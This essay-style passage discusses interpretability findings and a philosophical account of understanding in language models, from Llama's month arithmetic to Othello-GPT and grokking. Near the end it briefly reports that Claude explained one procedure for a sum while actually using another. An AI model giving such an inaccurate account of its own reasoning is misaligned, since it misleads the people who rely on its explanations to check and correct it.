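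*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. It does not count round a circle of months, even though models represent months that way. The addition relies on 28 units, about 0.2% of those in one part of a single layer, and the model uses the same units for other questions of this kind. Groups of these units track where the total falls in repeating cycles. The numbers 4, 9, 14 and 19 all fall at the same point in a cycle of five, so the model combines that cycle with others to identify 14.

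Beckmann and Queloz offer a theory of what such findings mean. They take understanding to be a matter of grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds, each with its own internal sign:

- **Understanding a concept.** A single internal state responds to the same thing under many descriptions. One in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude said that it was the bridge.
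- **Understanding how things stand.** Internal states are linked as the facts are, and may change as the facts do. Othello-GPT's record of the board is their main example.
- **Understanding a principle.** A compact procedure takes the place of memorised cases. A small network learnt addition that starts again at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first it memorised the examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums shot up to nearly 100%. Researchers found that it had learnt to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotation.

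Evidence from inside a model can also correct a hasty conclusion drawn from its mistakes, which the robustness strategy relies on. Researchers trained a small model to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. It did badly when they forced it to make detours, so they concluded that it was far from having learnt the street map. According to Queloz and Beckmann, a later study found that the model did contain an accurate map but lost track of where the taxi was on detours.

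### Whether useful structure is understanding

A sceptic can accept all these findings and reply that useful internal structure isn't yet understanding. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a version of this reply about climate models. Someone who knows what to look for can find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, but nobody thinks the model understands jet streams. Likewise, researchers can find a representation of an Othello board in a network that doesn't understand what a board is.

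Beckmann and Queloz answer that Othello-GPT stores the state of each square in a simple form, and that the experiments with an altered board show that it uses this record, so the record's match with the board is more than a chance correlation. This doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because changing the winds in a climate model would also change the storms it forecasts, and that wouldn't show that the model understands weather.

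The definition of understanding in Queloz and Beckmann's later paper has a similar problem. They say a model understands what it is doing when its answer comes from internal machinery that suits the task and reflects the relations that matter to it, and when that machinery is active, correctly applied and in control of the answer. A pocket calculator seems to meet these conditions for addition, yet most people would say it understands no more than Searle's adding machine. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that they are defining a notion useful for deciding when to trust AI systems, but then the sceptic can grant that models understand in this sense and deny that they understand in the ordinary one.

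They might also say that a calculator's abilities are too narrow. Llama uses its addition for months as well as plain numbers, which a calculator can't do without a person to translate. But *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that, on a wider range of questions, Llama got every answer right when the total was 12 or less, but only 36.3% right over all totals up to 96. Many people would also struggle to say at once which month comes 80 months after May. Most could work it out given time, so a fair test would let the model write down its working too.

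The sceptic's reply also applies to brains, in which researchers have found cells that help track a person's location. If structure of this kind can never be evidence of understanding in a model, it shouldn't be evidence in a person either. It would be more reasonable to ask how closely a model's abilities are connected. A doctor who changed her mind about whether a patient had preeclampsia would change her questions, her explanation and her advice about treatment. But Claude's account of how it did a sum shows that a model can explain one procedure while using another. Researchers who suppress the preeclampsia units could also ask Claude to explain its diagnosis and recommend a treatment, and see whether those answers change too.
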